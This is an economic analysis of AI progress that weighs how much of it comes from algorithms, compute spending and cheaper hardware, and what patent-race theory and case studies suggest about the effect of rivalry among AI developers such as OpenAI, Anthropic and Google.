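The transformer, the design behind current language models, gained more over the LSTM, an older design, as training runs grew. Epoch AI's reading of the curves makes the transformer 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and estimated a 352-fold gain. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text added a further factor of 3.7. Measured in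 doublings, these two changes account for 88% of a total 3,360-fold gain.

At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period was only about 20-fold. A developer who adopted every new idea but never trained with more than 10^16 FLOP would therefore have achieved 37% of the doublings in that 3,360-fold gain. The other 63% came from using the same ideas in larger runs, which developers achieved mostly by spending more.

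If compute growth accounts for 63% of algorithmic progress, the shares in the first row of the table change. Splitting that portion between spending and cheaper computing in their existing proportions raises spending's share from 46% to 66% and cheaper computing's to 19%, and lowers the share of better methods to 15%.

This adjustment is rough. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures rely on extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two designs' scaling rates by 25% either way, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain. Their study ends in 2023 and leaves out training in step-by-step reasoning.

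Dependence on scale also makes a single rate of algorithmic progress hard to interpret. Suppose developers stop inventing and train the same kind of transformer with more compute each year. Their models' efficiency would grow about 63% a year relative to an LSTM trained with the same compute, but wouldn't grow at all relative to a basic transformer. A forecaster who reads the 63% as a rate of discovery would wrongly expect it to continue even if compute stopped growing.

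*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as a developer has enough training compute to use them. Once compute falls short, even a large improvement in algorithms has no effect until the developer gets more.

GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025. The best models gain about 0.55 units a year on that scale, so OpenAI got about a year's worth of progress without a larger final run. It still paid for that progress through R&D compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* puts OpenAI's spending on this compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

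### What developers pay for better methods

Most of that money went on research rather than final training runs. Epoch AI used press reports of OpenAI's total compute costs in 2024 to estimate how much the company spent training the models it released between April 2024 and March 2025. The estimate covers only the run that produced each released model, not the trial runs before it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* restates the result that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments.

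The same pattern appears at smaller companies. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took 12.2% of R&D compute at the Chinese developer MiniMax in 2025, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, and describes this as closer to OpenAI's share. Including MiniMax's video models, which the estimate leaves out, would raise the figure to roughly 20%. At 12.2%, a developer spends about seven dollars on other R&D computing for each dollar it spends on final runs. Some of that other spending presumably goes to failed runs and unreleased models rather than better methods.

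The three-way split counts only the cost of final runs as spending. If experiments lead to a better method, the split leaves out their cost and counts the benefit as algorithmic progress. The shares in the table therefore understate what money contributes, even before any adjustment for scale.

Experiments are expensive partly because small ones can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A developer can find out which ones fail only by paying for a larger test. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that developers with less compute find it harder to run experiments, and that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

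Developers also buy better data. To measure how much data matters, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on different combinations of model design and training text, using one published design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. On a set of mostly multiple-choice tests, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design cut it by a factor of 3.7.

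Multiplying those two numbers gives 44, but the newest text and design together saved only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments showed a similar shortfall when gains were combined. The balance between data and design may also differ at the frontier. The largest runs here used 10^19 FLOP, about a fifty-millionth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Patel and Han point out that small models benefit more from carefully chosen text, and that many design improvements matter because they keep very large runs from breaking down.

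The experiment used public text collections that were mostly filtered versions of the same web pages, so it doesn't show how much the gains cost. According to Epoch AI, the frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

If every improvement in methods had been bought this way, AI developers' spending would explain 87% of the growth in the table's first row, and cheaper computing the remaining 13%. The 87% is an upper limit, because developers also use published ideas that they didn't pay for. DeepSeek also came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of OpenAI's training compute. But this is only partial evidence that progress can be cheap, because a company that is catching up benefits from the leader's earlier spending on research.

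### Is cheaper hardware the main driver?

A competing view gives most of the credit to cheaper chips. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, conclude that Moore's law is the dominant factor in AI progress. They treat AI research like any other form of production:

output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is their productivity. The exponents mean that 10% more computing raises output by about 2%, while 10% more researchers raise it by about 8%. Computing can still contribute more to growth in output, because it has grown so much faster. K doubles roughly every two years, almost entirely because computing gets cheaper. With an exponent of 0.2, that growth doubles output every ten years, which is how fast AI papers and patents have grown over the decades.

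Douglas and Verstyuk find that scores on AI benchmarks double every 2.5 to 3 years, so one doubling per decade from computing power explains only 25% to 30% of their growth. One explanation they offer is that AI has taken a growing share of all computing. Nvidia's revenue was equivalent to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. But a growing share means more spending on AI, which is a different cause from falling prices.

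The two accounts agree on how fast hardware gets cheaper. Epoch AI's figures imply that operations per dollar double every 1.9 years, close to the two-year doubling that Douglas and Verstyuk use. Over the same recent period, spending on training runs has doubled every 6.6 months. Cheaper hardware may well have been the main driver through decades of modest AI budgets, but since 2020 it has accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in training compute.

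Counting operations may understate what newer chips can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that worldwide capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures are about running models rather than training them, so they don't change the shares in the table, but the table omits this benefit of better hardware.

The exponent of 0.2 is also doubtful for frontier developers. Douglas and Verstyuk took it from American research firms in general, where pay makes up about 80% of the value they add. At that ratio, OpenAI's $9 billion of R&D compute in 2025 would imply a payroll of $36 billion, which is implausible. Computing, which the company has to pay for, probably contributes more to its research than the exponent suggests.

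Making computing cheaper also costs money. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020) that keeping Moore's law going took ever more researchers. Chip companies have to recover what they spend on research from their customers, including AI developers. Falling chip prices count separately from spending only because a developer benefits from them without raising its own budget.

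## When does rivalry make a discovery come sooner?

Higher spending explains perhaps a third to a half of the recent growth in effective compute. Rivalry can affect the pace by changing how much developers spend or how much progress they get for that money. Economists have studied the effects of rivalry since the 1970s with models of patent races, in which several firms pursue one invention and the first to succeed takes the prize.

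### One budget, split four ways

These models start from a project's hazard rate, which is its chance of succeeding per year, given that it has not yet succeeded. If the rate stays constant, the average wait is one divided by the rate, so a project with a hazard rate of 10% per year takes 10 years on average.

Four independent projects of that size have a combined rate of 40%, because their rates add up. The first success then comes after 2.5 years on average. But the four projects together also cost four times as much as one. To separate the effect of having rivals from the effect of having more money, suppose that the four must share the first project's budget, so each gets a quarter of it. If a project's success rate grows with its budget to the power a, then

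success rate of each project = 10% × (1/4)ᵃ

average wait for the first success = 10 × 4ᵃ⁻¹ years

| Exponent a | Success rate of each small project | Combined rate | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (square root) | 5% | 20% | 5 years |
| 1 | 2.5% | 10% | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1.25% | 5% | 20 years |

With an exponent of 0.5, a project needs four times the money to double its success rate, so several small projects get more from the same budget than one large one. With an exponent of 1.5, one large project does better, and splitting its resources doubles the wait. Some AI work is of this second kind, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains from better methods appeared only in large training runs.

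Even then, rivalry can speed up discovery if it attracts enough extra money. At an exponent of 1.5, four rivals match the single project once their combined budget is 59% larger.

The example also assumes that the projects are independent. If four teams run the same experiments in the same order, they take as long as one team. Secrecy makes such duplication more likely, because teams that hide their failures leave others to repeat them. Using different approaches makes it less likely that all the teams fail. If each approach has an even chance of being a dead end, four teams using the same approach will all fail half the time, but four teams using unrelated approaches will all fail only one time in 16.

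### When each firm sets its own budget

In a real race, firms choose how much to spend, and they take their rivals into account. Loury (1979) models this in *Market Structure and Innovation*. Each firm pays a sum at the start for a constant success rate, and its chance of winning is its own rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates. A new rival lowers every other firm's chance of winning, so each firm invests less. Loury showed that the combined rate still rises, and the discovery comes sooner on average, provided that firms don't react too strongly to one another's spending.

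Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reply with the same main title, changed the assumption about how firms pay for research. In their model, each firm pays a running cost that ends as soon as any firm wins. A new rival still lowers each firm's chance of winning, but it also shortens how long each firm expects to pay. The second effect is stronger, so each firm spends more per year when it has more rivals.

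An invented case gives a sense of the difference. Suppose that a firm's success rate grows with the square root of its spending, that firms discount future money at 10% a year, and that the prize is just large enough for a firm without rivals to choose a success rate of 10%. Solving the two models gives these results:

| Number of firms | Paying at the start: rate of each firm | Average wait | Paying as they go: rate of each firm | Average wait |
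|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 years | 10% | 10 years |
| 2 | 9.4% | 5.3 years | 11.8% | 4.2 years |
| 4 | 7.8% | 3.2 years | 13.2% | 1.9 years |

If the four firms had ignored one another and kept to 10% each, the wait would have been 2.5 years. So in both models, most of the speed-up comes from having more firms with their own money. The change in each firm's behaviour has a smaller effect, which can shorten or lengthen the wait.

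Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, considers running costs more realistic than upfront costs, because a firm can stop its research once a rival has won. This applies more to an AI developer that rents its computing than to one that has already paid for a data centre.

Speeding up a discovery may still cost more than it is worth. Loury found that each firm spends more than would be best for society because it ignores how its spending lowers its rivals' chances of winning. If small projects are inefficient, too many firms also enter, and each stays too small to get the most progress per dollar. Lee and Wilde confirmed the overspending and excess entry, but found that the result about firm size depends on assuming that firms pay for their research upfront.

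### When rivals can copy the winner

In both models, the first firm to succeed gets everything and the others get nothing. Reinganum's (1989) survey of this research, *The Timing of Innovation*, lists this among the assumptions common to all the basic race models. Her 1982 model relaxes it by letting the other firms copy a success immediately and at no cost, each earning an imitator's reward. Firms in that model build up private knowledge until a deadline, and give up if none has succeeded by then.

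With perfect patent protection, the imitator's reward is zero and the model reproduces Lee and Wilde's result that more rivals make each firm work harder. A larger reward for imitators makes every firm do less research before the deadline. Firms still do some research even if copying pays as well as inventing, because a firm that waits may find that nobody has invented anything to copy.

More rivals can then delay the discovery. In one of Reinganum's examples, imitators earn as much as the inventor, and each of n firms ends up with

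4P ÷ (n + 1)²

where P is what the invention would be worth to a firm with a patent on it. Each of two firms would earn 44% of P, but each of four would earn only 16%. By her formulas, each of the four firms does 64% less research just before the deadline than each of the two would. The four together do 28% less than the two, so in this case doubling the number of rivals slows the race down.

The timing of a discovery depends as much on how long the winner can keep its advantage as on how many rivals it has. If rivals can easily copy the discovery, a forecaster can't assume that another entrant will make it come sooner.

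### Leaders, laggards and the human genome

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that these models also simplify by making a firm's chance of success depend only on its current research, so nobody can pull ahead and everyone competes hard until the end. At the opposite extreme, other models remove all uncertainty about how long research takes. The slightest lead then makes rivals drop out, and the leader can work at a monopolist's pace.

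The race to sequence the human genome does not fit either kind of model, according to Doraszelski (2003). The publicly funded Human Genome Project had a long head start when a private company, Celera Genomics, challenged it in 1998. The public project responded by moving its target date from 2005 to 2003 and working much faster during 1999. Models in which no competitor can be ahead cannot explain this response. In models where research proceeds in stages, the laggard gives way to the leader, but Celera entered the race despite being behind.

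The public project met the new target, finishing in April 2003. If it would otherwise have finished in 2005, Celera's challenge cut the remaining time from seven years to five. The rivalry probably saved no more time than that, and perhaps less, because faster sequencing machines arrived in the same years and both sides used them. Meeting the earlier date also took extra effort and money, so the case does not show that rivalry got more out of a fixed budget.

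Celera and the public project announced their drafts of the human genome together in June 2000, though Doraszelski writes that Celera completed a draft that year and beat the public project. Celera's published sequence also drew on data that the public project had released for anyone to use. Celera was therefore fast partly because its rival shared data, which would not have happened in a race between two secretive companies.

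### Is there a best amount of competition?

Economists have disagreed for decades about whether competition helps innovation. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) traces the disagreement to Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. Schumpeter argued in 1943 that competition reduces the profits an inventor hopes to earn and so weakens the incentive to invent. Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a competitive firm does, because the new profits partly replace ones it already has.

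In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) combined the two arguments by separating firms that are level with their rivals from firms that are behind. When firms are level, fierce competition leaves them little profit unless they innovate, so they try to get ahead of one another. A firm that is behind expects little profit even if it catches up, and stronger competition discourages it further. As competition increases, more industries have one leader and other firms behind it, so this discouragement eventually outweighs the incentive to get ahead. Innovation therefore rises with competition at first and then falls, in an inverted U.

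They tested this on 311 firms in 17 British industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited often, and competition by profit margins. A score of 1 means that firms make no profit beyond their costs, including the cost of capital, and a score of 0.95 means an average margin of 5% of sales. Their preferred estimate is

log of expected patents = 387.46 × c − 204.55 × c² + effects of industry and year

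where c is the competition score. The curve peaks at 0.947, very close to the median of 0.95. Moving from the peak to a margin of 10% lowers expected patents by 36%, and removing the margin altogether lowers them by 44%.

Innovation can itself change how competitive an industry is, for example when a successful inventor drives out its rivals. So Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition that came from government policy, such as privatisations in the 1980s and the European single market, and found almost the same curve. They also found the shape when they measured research spending instead of patents, but that sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

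This is better evidence that the effect of competition can change direction than that any particular level of competition is best. Profit margins also can't be used to work out the number of rivals, since two firms can compete fiercely and ten can collude. Griffith, who worked on both studies, and Van Reenen describe the wider evidence as mixed. In earlier work with Richard Blundell, they found that more competitive industries produced more innovations, but that within an industry the firms with the largest market shares innovated most. None of these studies measures how long a given discovery took.

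### Contests with more and fewer rivals

Reinganum, who had published her own model in 1982, observed in *Practical Implications of Game Theoretic Models of R and D* (1983) that each model gives a clear answer but the answers conflict, which makes empirical tests more important. Contests are useful for such tests because many people try to solve the same problem and researchers can see every result, including the losers'.

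In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani studied programming contests that the company TopCoder ran between 2001 and 2007. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and a correct answer earned fewer points the longer it took, so scores partly measured speed. TopCoder divided each contest into "rooms" of up to 20 people, almost all with at least 15. People in a room worked on the same problems and competed mainly against each other. Room sizes varied largely by accident, since entrants rarely came in multiples of 20 and some signed up but never appeared.

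Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare larger and smaller rooms facing the same problem, after allowing for differences in skill. Their data cover 645 problems and 9,661 combinations of room and problem. Each additional rival lowered the average score by 4.63 points, so going from 15 contestants to 20 lowered it by about 23 points, or 8% of the average score of 283. This fits the idea that people try less hard when they are less likely to win.

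For someone who needs only one good solution, the best score matters much more than the average. The best score in a room fell by 0.88 points per additional rival, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Having more people try raised the chance that one of them would do exceptionally well, which roughly made up for the loss of effort.

The balance depended on the type of problem. About half the problems each belonged to a single field and had a standard method. One was to work out how far a stack of playing cards can reach over the edge of a table. On problems of this kind, each additional rival lowered the best score by 5.46 points. Other problems combined several fields and had no obvious method. One, about scoring chances in a basketball game, drew on geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. On problems that combined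 fields, the estimated effect of each additional rival was a gain of about 2.2 points in the best score.

The difference between the two types is statistically significant. The gain of 2.2 on the harder type is less certain, because it is the sum of two estimates with standard errors of 2.44 and 3.10. The safer conclusion is that additional rivals do less harm when nobody knows which approach will work. On routine problems, the best answer from a room of 20 people was worse than the best answer from a room of 15.

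Each additional rival in a TopCoder contest lowered scores by 9.4 points at the 90th percentile and by 1.7 points at the 25th. Boudreau and colleagues caution that part of this gap may come from the scoring scale, since people near zero can't lose many points. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* shows that, in theory, highly expert contestants may instead work harder when more people enter, because they need a better result to win, but TopCoder's scores show no general sign of this.

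These results may not carry over to the start of a race, when a lone team gains its first one or two rivals. TopCoder's contestants also couldn't respond to a rival by raising more money or working longer. In the patent-race models, firms respond mainly by changing how much they spend.

DARPA, the American defence research agency, gave teams more freedom to do so in its driverless-vehicle contests. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest over a course of about 142 miles in the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started, none finished, and the best drove just over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005, over 132 miles, in which 23 vehicles started and five finished.

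The change took 19 months, but it is hard to say how much of it came from rivalry, because the teams also learned from the public failure of 2004 and no comparable group worked without a prize. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours, and the runner-up took about eleven minutes longer, so the first successful drive would have come almost as soon without Stanford's team. Cancelling the contest might have delayed it much more, because the prize and the publicity attracted teams that might not have worked on the problem otherwise.

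### Speed, quality and caution

Rivals can also finish sooner by doing less thorough work. *Race to the Bottom* (2025), by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, examines this among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists deposit these structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that records objective measures of their quality. Hill and Stein used what was known about each molecule beforehand to predict how important its structure would be.

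Structures predicted to be more important attracted more competition, and scientists completed them faster but at lower quality. This pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that much of the loss in quality came from rushing rather than from important molecules being harder to study.

Measuring pace by the date of the first result can overstate how much time rivalry saved. If the first structure is rough, scientists who need a more accurate one have to wait while somebody redoes part of the work, so rivalry saves them much less time than it saves those who can use the rough version.

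Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman apply a related idea to AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain level of skill and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Its score is

score = skill − caution

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of caution is then the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team can make up for lower skill by being less careful, but if it wins that way, everyone faces a greater risk.

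The model predicts that teams will be less cautious when there are more of them and when they care more about losing to one another. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities. These effects are strongest when differences in skill are small compared with the advantage a team can gain by taking risks.

None of this gives a date, because some team always wins and the scores only determine which one. To draw a conclusion about pace, a forecaster also has to assume that caution takes time and estimate how much. If safety work takes three months of a two-year project, a team that drops all of it finishes at most three months sooner, and an accident could easily delay the team by more than that.

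## What has rivalry among AI developers changed?

Rivalry among AI developers can change the pace of AI progress by leading them to spend more, release finished models sooner, or copy each other's methods. Extra spending can increase the amount of work done. An earlier release only changes when outsiders see a result, and copying gives more companies an ability that one already has.

### More spending

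Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on it in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. In July 2026 Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

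Developers' sales have grown faster still. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. In September 2026 it was nearly $70 billion, according to unnamed sources cited in the Axios article *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Annualised revenue scales up a recent period's sales to a full year, so a fast-growing company has not yet earned that much in a year.

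Such reports about Anthropic can now be checked against its accounts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October, and the company amended it a week later. Reuters, citing a single source, had reported an annual run rate above $65 billion at the end of July. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, so the report was about right.

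These figures vary in reliability. The four companies' capex figures for 2025 come from audited annual accounts, but those for 2026 are forecasts. American rules require the annual accounts in a share offering to be audited, and this requirement covers Anthropic's 2025 results. Its 2026 results are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. OpenAI's run rates come from its executives and press reports.

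Anthropic has also signed contracts worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, a rate of about $39 billion a year, so its commitments for the next year are 1.8 times its current spending. Spending in later years is less certain. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports an earlier total of up to $807 billion and says some agreements are conditional.

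Adding these contracts to the four companies' capex would count the same computers twice. The contracts include at least $110 billion with Amazon and $121.3 billion with Google, and both companies use capex to build the data centres that Anthropic rents.

The contracts also tie competitors together financially. Google, whose Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude, has committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. SpaceXAI, which makes the competing Grok models, will rent up to $120.5 billion of computing to Anthropic over terms extending into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Some of the money for AI development therefore comes from companies that profit even when a competitor's model beats their own.

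More money doesn't immediately mean more computing. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half its compute bill, on capacity under short-term contracts, which it says costs significantly more than under multi-year ones. This was the main reason it made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic was short of computing even though it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. If short-term capacity costs 50% more (an invented figure), $5 billion buys only what $3.3 billion would buy under a multi-year contract, and the rest of the money adds nothing to progress.

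Anthropic then raised another $81.3 billion, a record, in its November listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Competitors were looking for money in the same weeks. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* mentions Meta's plan to sell up to $95 billion of new shares and SpaceX's $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers. All this can pay for data centres that open in 2027 or later, but it can't do much for models already in training.

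In its filing, Anthropic warns that the differences between advanced models may narrow and says that staying competitive takes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Such warnings are weak evidence of what drives a company's decisions, because lawyers advise companies to list every conceivable risk. Better evidence is that over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer in that position can't stop releasing new models for long without losing much of its income, or at least its growth.

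### Earlier releases

Rivalry can shorten the time between finishing a model and releasing it, but by no more than the length of that gap. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which describes the model's risks and testing, training ended in August 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so an earlier release could have saved at most about seven months.

Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of a rival prompting a company to release work it had already done. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had presented a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, but had let only limited groups try it. In December 2022 CNBC reported that Google's managers had told staff that a wrong answer would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Later that month the New York Times reported that management had declared a "code red". Google announced its chatbot, Bard,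 on 6 February 2023 and opened it to American and British users on 21 March. Bard ran on a lighter version of LaMDA, so ChatGPT affected the timing of Google's release rather than its ability to build such a model.

In April 2023 Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave faster progress as a reason. The merged laboratory released the first Gemini models that December. Pooling computing may well have helped, but nobody can say when the separate laboratories would have produced a similar model. If the merger did save time, competition from other companies helped by leading Google to end the rivalry between its own laboratories.

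Competition from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, may have influenced the terms on which OpenAI released its o3-mini model more than the release date. DeepSeek published its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025 for anyone to download. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that his company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had said in December that it was aiming for the end of January, and on 17 January Altman wrote that the model was final and about two weeks away. OpenAI let free users try o3-mini, and in February it began to show them more of the model's reasoning, which R1 already displayed in full.

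OpenAI declared its own code red on 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, and The Wall Street Journal reported that his memo postponed work on advertising and on agents for shopping and health. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo, which is far too little time to develop a leading model. According to The Verge, OpenAI had originally planned the release for later in December, so the pressure saved three weeks at most. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the model had been in development for many months. Moving people from advertising to ChatGPT may have sped up later work, but it also delayed products meant to earn money.

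Meta tried to speed up its AI development after its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025. In June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Meta also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Axios reported on the new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about ten months after the Scale deal.

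The hiring probably got Meta a better model sooner than its old team would have built one. The gain for the industry is smaller, because each researcher who moved also left a project behind. Hiring from competitors advances the state of the art only if people do more useful work in their new jobs or high pay attracts newcomers to the field.

Releasing models sooner can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose developers used to hold finished models for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and rivalry cuts this to one month over two years. The models released in those 24 months then reflect 30 months of work, so progress appears 25% faster. Once the delay stops shrinking, the apparent rate falls back to the true one. Even under these generous assumptions, shorter delays would explain only a small part of the acceleration on the ECI, where yearly gains nearly doubled from April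 2024.

### Faster copying

Open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI figures cited in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. At the recent rate of progress, that lag equals just under five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In November 2024, Epoch AI put the lag at roughly a year. It appears to have shrunk since then, but Epoch AI has also changed its methods, so the size of the drop is less certain.

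Reasoning models spread quickly among developers. DeepSeek published R1 just over four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, even though OpenAI had kept its method secret. DeepSeek then described its own method in a paper, which left the next developers with less to work out.

Developers can also catch up through distillation, and the company whose model they copy may earn revenue from them as paying customers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* notes that Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation and that its amended filing gives no new detail on how much revenue comes from it.

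In the theory of races, easy copying weakens the incentive to invent. A four-month lead still seems worth paying for, at least for a company of Anthropic's size. In four months at its third-quarter rates, Anthropic takes in about $23 billion and spends about $13 billion on compute. Some of that revenue would remain without the lead, since customers also pay for reliability and products built around the model.

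Companies that copy the leading AI models have so far gained a larger share of usage than of spending. On Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to different AI models, open models processed 13% of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending, according to TechCentral.ie. These figures cover only one platform, whose customers can switch models easily, so other buyers may be moving more slowly.

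Copying matters most to people waiting for a task to become affordable. The research firm Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026. Better methods and cheaper chips account for some of that 97% fall. Competition lowers prices further when companies accept thinner margins, as Anthropic may have done when it cut the price of its Claude Opus model by 20% in September.

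### Did rivalry cause the acceleration?

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader held it for seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. Progress sped up in the same period, as we would expect if close rivalry makes developers work faster.

The lead can change often without anyone working harder, though. If four developers each release a model every 28 weeks, with the releases evenly spaced and each model slightly better than the last, the lead changes every seven weeks. This would happen even if all four would have kept the same schedules without competitors. Faster progress from any source also makes each new model more likely to beat the current leader, so the acceleration may have caused some of the lead changes.

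Reasoning models are a competing explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and Epoch AI found that models without reasoning training improved much more slowly. Reuters had reported on an early form of this work, then known as Q*, in November 2023, when GPT-4 was still well ahead on this index. OpenAI was therefore already developing the period's most important new technique before any competitor had caught up. It could still see competitors coming, though, and rivalry may have mattered more in the months after o1-preview's release, when they adopted and improved the technique.

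Some of the more recent gains may come from using AI to develop AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR at Anthropic. On an internal version of the ECI, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR's investigators think automated research is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued, but their reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't check them.

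Even if automated research explains the acceleration in AI progress, rivalry may still contribute to it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to competitors unless it can use AI to automate its own research. If that claim is right, competition is one reason for the automation, and a forecaster who credited both competition and automation with the full acceleration would count some of it twice.

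The 17 lead changes all come from one industry in one period, so they don't count as 17 separate tests of the effect of rivalry. A proper test would need a similar industry with only one developer, and no such industry exists.

### Would the money have come anyway?

Investors may have put money into AI because it was producing results, and they might have done so even if there had been only one developer to fund. Anthropic's accounts give this view considerable support.

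| Period | Revenue | Spending on compute | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $10.56 |
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $2.01 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | $0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $0.58 |

In 2023 Anthropic spent more than ten dollars on compute for each dollar it earned, so investors were paying for results they hoped to see later. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its compute spending rose 3.8-fold and its revenue 14-fold. Developers' efforts to keep up with one another don't by themselves explain why sales would grow so much faster than costs. Growing customer demand would have led even a monopolist to want more computing.

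A company without competitors might also have been better able to pay for this work. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), price reductions on new models and contractual discounts cut Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. A company without competitors would have had less reason to give up this money.

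Arrow, by contrast, argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate because a new product partly replaces its own sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would earn $10 billion, with $6 billion coming from new uses and $4 billion from customers who would otherwise buy from a competitor. A monopolist already has those customers, so the model is worth only $6 billion to it, while a developer with competitors would spend up to $10 billion. But if competition also lowers prices by 40%, the $10 billion falls to $6 billion, and both companies have the same incentive to invest. A competitive industry would still have several developers investing instead of one, although some of their spending would duplicate work.

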